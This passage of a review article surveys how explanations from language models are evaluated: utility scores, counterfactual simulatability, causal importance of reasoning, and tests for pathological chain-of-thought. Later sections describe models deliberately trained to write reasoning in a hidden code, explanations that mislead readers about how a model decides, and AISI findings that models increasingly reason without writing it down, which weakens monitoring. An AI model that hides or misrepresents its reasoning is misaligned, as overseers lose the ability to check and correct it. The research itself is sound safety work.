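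$$g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{wrong without the explanation, right with it} \\ 0 & \text{right both times} \\ -1 & \text{wrong with the explanation} \end{cases}$$

GEN-U is the most common value. An explanation with the values 1, 1, 0, 1 and −1 therefore scores 1.

GEN-U's association with the human categories was 0.227 on Theil's U, which measures the proportion by which knowing one category reduces uncertainty about another. This coefficient isn't on the same scale as η, but GEN-U clearly did better than BERTScore. Some of the association may come from easy questions, which both people and T5 can answer without help. Agreement on those questions wouldn't show that GEN-U identifies good explanations.

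Using GEN-U as a training reward for T5-Large raised the share of useful explanations from 15.1% to 17.0% and lowered the share that were not useful from 44.1% to 40.2%. The test set had about 460 questions, so the first change amounts to only nine more useful explanations and could easily be chance. The model's accuracy also fell by two percentage points. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that GEN-U still correlates weakly with how useful explanations are to people.

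### Ratings that don't match usefulness

Ratings are easier to collect than people's answers before and after they read an explanation, but they may not measure the same thing. *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirenius and colleagues, 2022) compared a model that only wrote explanations with one that also predicted the answers. The first model's explanations scored higher for validity, factual correctness and similarity to the references, but they were no more useful to a classifier that received them as extra input.

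Kunz and colleagues suggest that the second model's invented statements may have given the classifier helpful context, even though they lowered the model's scores on most of the measures. A false statement can also help a person, as in the Capone example. But for anyone who wants valid reasoning, it may be right for such statements to receive lower ratings. So neither ratings nor usefulness is a complete standard, and similarity scores could agree with one but not the other.

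Usefulness also depended on which explanations the classifier was trained on. On the harder of two datasets, classifiers trained on human-written explanations failed on machine-written ones. After further training on machine-written explanations, they learned to separate reliable from unreliable information.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

An explanation can also help people predict a model's behaviour. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by measuring counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answers to related questions. Label leakage is less of a problem in this test, because an explanation that states the original answer doesn't necessarily reveal the answer to a changed question.

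Language models wrote the new questions, and people decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each. If C is the set of questions for which it implied an answer, h(x) the answer the reader expects and M(x) the model's actual answer, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions in } C \text{ with } h(x) = M(x)}{\text{all questions in } C}$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity of two questions in } C$$

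Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would then expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. The table extends this example with invented answers and a narrower explanation. Similarity is the number of words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring "can".

| Explanation | Changed questions | Expected answers | Model's answers | Precision | Generality |
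|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All birds can fly | Can penguins fly? Can sparrows fly? Can ostriches fly? | Yes, yes, yes | No, yes, no | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Eagles have wings strong enough for flight | Can bald eagles fly? Can golden eagles fly? | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Neither explanation covers bats, so "Can bats fly?" would not count in either row. The narrower explanation is more precise but covers fewer cases. Chen and colleagues also used BLEU and embeddings to measure how similar questions were. BLEU suits this task better than grading explanations, though two questions about the same point can still look diverse if their wording differs.

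The study covered StrategyQA and a task in which a model chooses the better of two replies to a post. People predicted the models' answers for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 predicted them for the other task. The models explained their answers either by reasoning step by step beforehand or by justifying them afterwards.

| Model and explanation | Precision, StrategyQA (%) | Precision, choosing replies (%) |
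|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, before answering | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3.5, after answering | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4, before answering | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4, after answering | 83.9 | 91.5 |

Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. Writing the reasoning before the answer made no clear difference, although reasoning written first could have influenced the answer. As a check, the researchers forced a model to defend answers it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The measure can therefore detect explanations that contradict the model's behaviour.

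A sensible explanation can still mislead readers about how a model will answer similar questions. GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly would not be hard to find.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic. Among explanations of the same question, precision and plausibility were almost unrelated (Pearson correlation 0.012, Spearman 0.021). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388 and 0.376, so disagreement between raters can't fully explain the result.

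However, noise in the precision estimates could hide a modest relationship. If an explanation's true precision is 0.8, an estimate from six questions has a standard error of about 0.16, more than twice the largest difference between the four systems on StrategyQA. The result still matters for similarity metrics because researchers such as Yuan, Sun and colleagues justify them as measures of plausibility. Even a metric that measured plausibility perfectly might provide little information about whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour.

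### How much explanations add

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well readers would do unaided. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, addressed this by dividing the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

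If explanations raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the normalised gain is 0.30, which means that they remove 30% of the errors.

The researchers had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, make and explain two-way decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case that differed in one or two features. The 7,000 pairs of cases came mostly from real datasets about health, business and income, along with moral dilemmas. Explanations improved the predictions for every model, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%.

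This is good evidence that explanations contain useful information about behaviour, but weaker evidence that they describe what happened inside the model. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Averaged by model family, the normalised gain was 28.0% to 33.2% with the replacements and 30.2% to 35.9% with the models' own explanations. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information about it that another model's don't, but the replacements gave at least 88% of the benefit.

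For the ten models with published error rates, all five predictors were wrong in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases even when they had the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

These readers were language models, and people may gain less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to modified StrategyQA questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.634, or 14 more correct predictions in 700, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's answer.

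On average, explanations raised a stronger LLM judge's accuracy by about 15 points and a weaker one's by about 30. These averages cover explanations from three models, while the human study covered only GPT-4's, so the comparison with people isn't exact. But on the questions people also answered, the LLM judge made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time. A large gain for an LLM judge is therefore poor evidence of a similar gain for people.

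Results also depend on how researchers change the question. People gained six points when the new version added relevant facts, but lost two on questions that GPT-3.5 had written. Hong and Roth suggest treating the choice of questions as part of the evaluation, since a different set could make the same explanation look more or less useful.

### Open-ended tasks and attempts at training

Most of these tests use questions with two possible answers. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the method to written output. Explanations helped readers predict a model's news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical advice. The researchers suggest that the method may suit tasks that depend on skill better than those that depend on knowledge. To predict medical advice, a reader may need to know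 what the model believes as well as how it reasons.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether five language models of different strengths could predict what two Qwen models would do when the prompt changed. Ordinary explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts did not help. When the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because they were confident and specific but often wrong. Mayne and colleagues got a different result, perhaps because their cases consisted of a few listed features that an explanation could easily mention.

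Another approach is to reward a model for reasoning that lets a second model predict its answers. Hase and Potts (2026) tried this with models of up to 235 billion parameters in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In some tests, they inserted a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" and trained the model to state when the cue had changed its answer. This raised a monitor's score for detecting the cue's influence by 35 points. Prediction improved by only about two points on more general changes to the questions, and the training did not carry over to cues against an answer.

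Explanations that look more human can be less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained a decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. A prompt that guided them with rationales produced smaller edits that agreed better with the evidence people had marked, but were less likely to change the model's own decision. A similarity score would probably have favoured these less faithful explanations.

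### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

Researchers can also alter the written reasoning and see whether the model changes its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did this by cutting the reasoning off after each token (a word or part of a word). For a reasoning text of T tokens, let pₖ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) compares each of these probabilities with the one after the full text:

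$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the probability of the answer is 0.9 at every point in a four-token text, CIR is 0 because the probability never changes. If it is 0.1 after each of the first three tokens and 0.9 after the fourth, CIR is about 0.40 bits.

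A second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the text makes sense by itself. The researchers delete the final answer wherever it appears and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, work it out from the remaining text, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answers on those tasks were largely fixed before it wrote any reasoning. On a matrix-transformation task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

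The training made reasoning worse on only some tasks, and both measures reliably improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better, so the written reasoning was apparently unnecessary. A little supervised training on good reasoning beforehand raised both measures. Adding CIR and SR to the reward also raised them and left accuracy about the same. The experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in much larger ones.

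In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) replaced the whole text instead of cutting it off, using three kinds of change to look for different faults.

| Measure | Change to the reasoning | Expected value | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove it | Above 0 | Near 0, because the model didn't need the text |
| Paraphrasability | Reword it but keep the meaning | Near 0 | Below 0, because the exact wording may carry a hidden code |
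| Substantivity | Replace it with equally long reasoning about another task | Above 0 | Near 0, because the content didn't matter |

If p is the probability of the answer with the original reasoning and p′ the probability after the change, necessity and substantivity are both

$$\frac{\log p - \log p'}{-(\log p + \log p')}$$

Paraphrasability has the opposite sign. The measure depends on the ratio of the two logarithms, which can exaggerate small changes. A fall in the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 gives 0.91, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 still gives 0.83, although the answer remains very likely. The values should therefore be read alongside the probabilities.

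To test the measures, Liu and colleagues trained faulty versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. One version learned to justify an answer already given in the prompt, another wrote its reasoning in a code, and a third wrote about an unrelated task. During training, each measure detected the fault it was meant to find, though the signal for coded reasoning was sometimes clearer early on than later.

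These cases were easier than a naturally occurring fault would be. The version that justified a given answer still had that answer in its prompt after the researchers removed the reasoning, so low necessity was almost guaranteed. Removing or replacing the reasoning can also put a model in a situation unlike its training, which alone may change its answer. Liu and colleagues note that passing all three tests doesn't prove that reasoning is faithful.

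### Relying on a text doesn't make it valid

A model can rely on an invalid reasoning step. If it would not have answered 8 without first writing "12 apples less the 5 sold leaves 8", the step's necessity is high. A valid step can also have a necessity close to zero, as when a model remembers the answer 7 and then adds a correct subtraction.

SR doesn't solve this problem. Once the researchers delete the 8, another model can work out the answer, 7, from "12 apples less the 5 sold", with or without the question. The two answers match, so SR is 1 even though the original reasoning was invalid and its answer wrong. Yu and colleagues describe SR as permissive because reasoning can score well even when it omits necessary steps. A low value is more informative because it means the text is too vague to determine the answer without the question.

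Shukla and colleagues cite a related objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that many supposed tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. If a model changes its answer when a reasoning step changes, the two outputs are connected, but the test doesn't show what computation connects them.

Shukla and colleagues propose a more specific but so far untried test of this connection. They would change one claim in the reasoning and record in advance how the answer should change. For example, if 12 apples became 13 and sales stayed at 5, the answer should rise from 7 to 8. The edit must leave every other claim unchanged, and independent checks must approve it before anyone sees the new answer. This would rule out some accidental changes, but it still tests only whether the answer relies on the reasoning, so their overall score also includes step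 verification.

### Reasoning that is never written

Some models now need less written reasoning to solve hard problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

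In one test, AISI had models solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty for people, not of how long the models took.

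This also affects tests that alter the reasoning. Liu and colleagues chose tasks that a model solved less than 20% of the time without written reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. Fewer tasks will meet that condition as models learn to solve more of them without written reasoning. Written solutions will then often have low necessity, even when they are valid.

If GPT-6 Astra solves a 40-minute problem silently and then writes out a solution, a verifier can check the steps and a student may learn from them. A necessity test might show that the model didn't need to write them. But neither these tests nor a comparison with a reference can recover the reasoning the model actually used.
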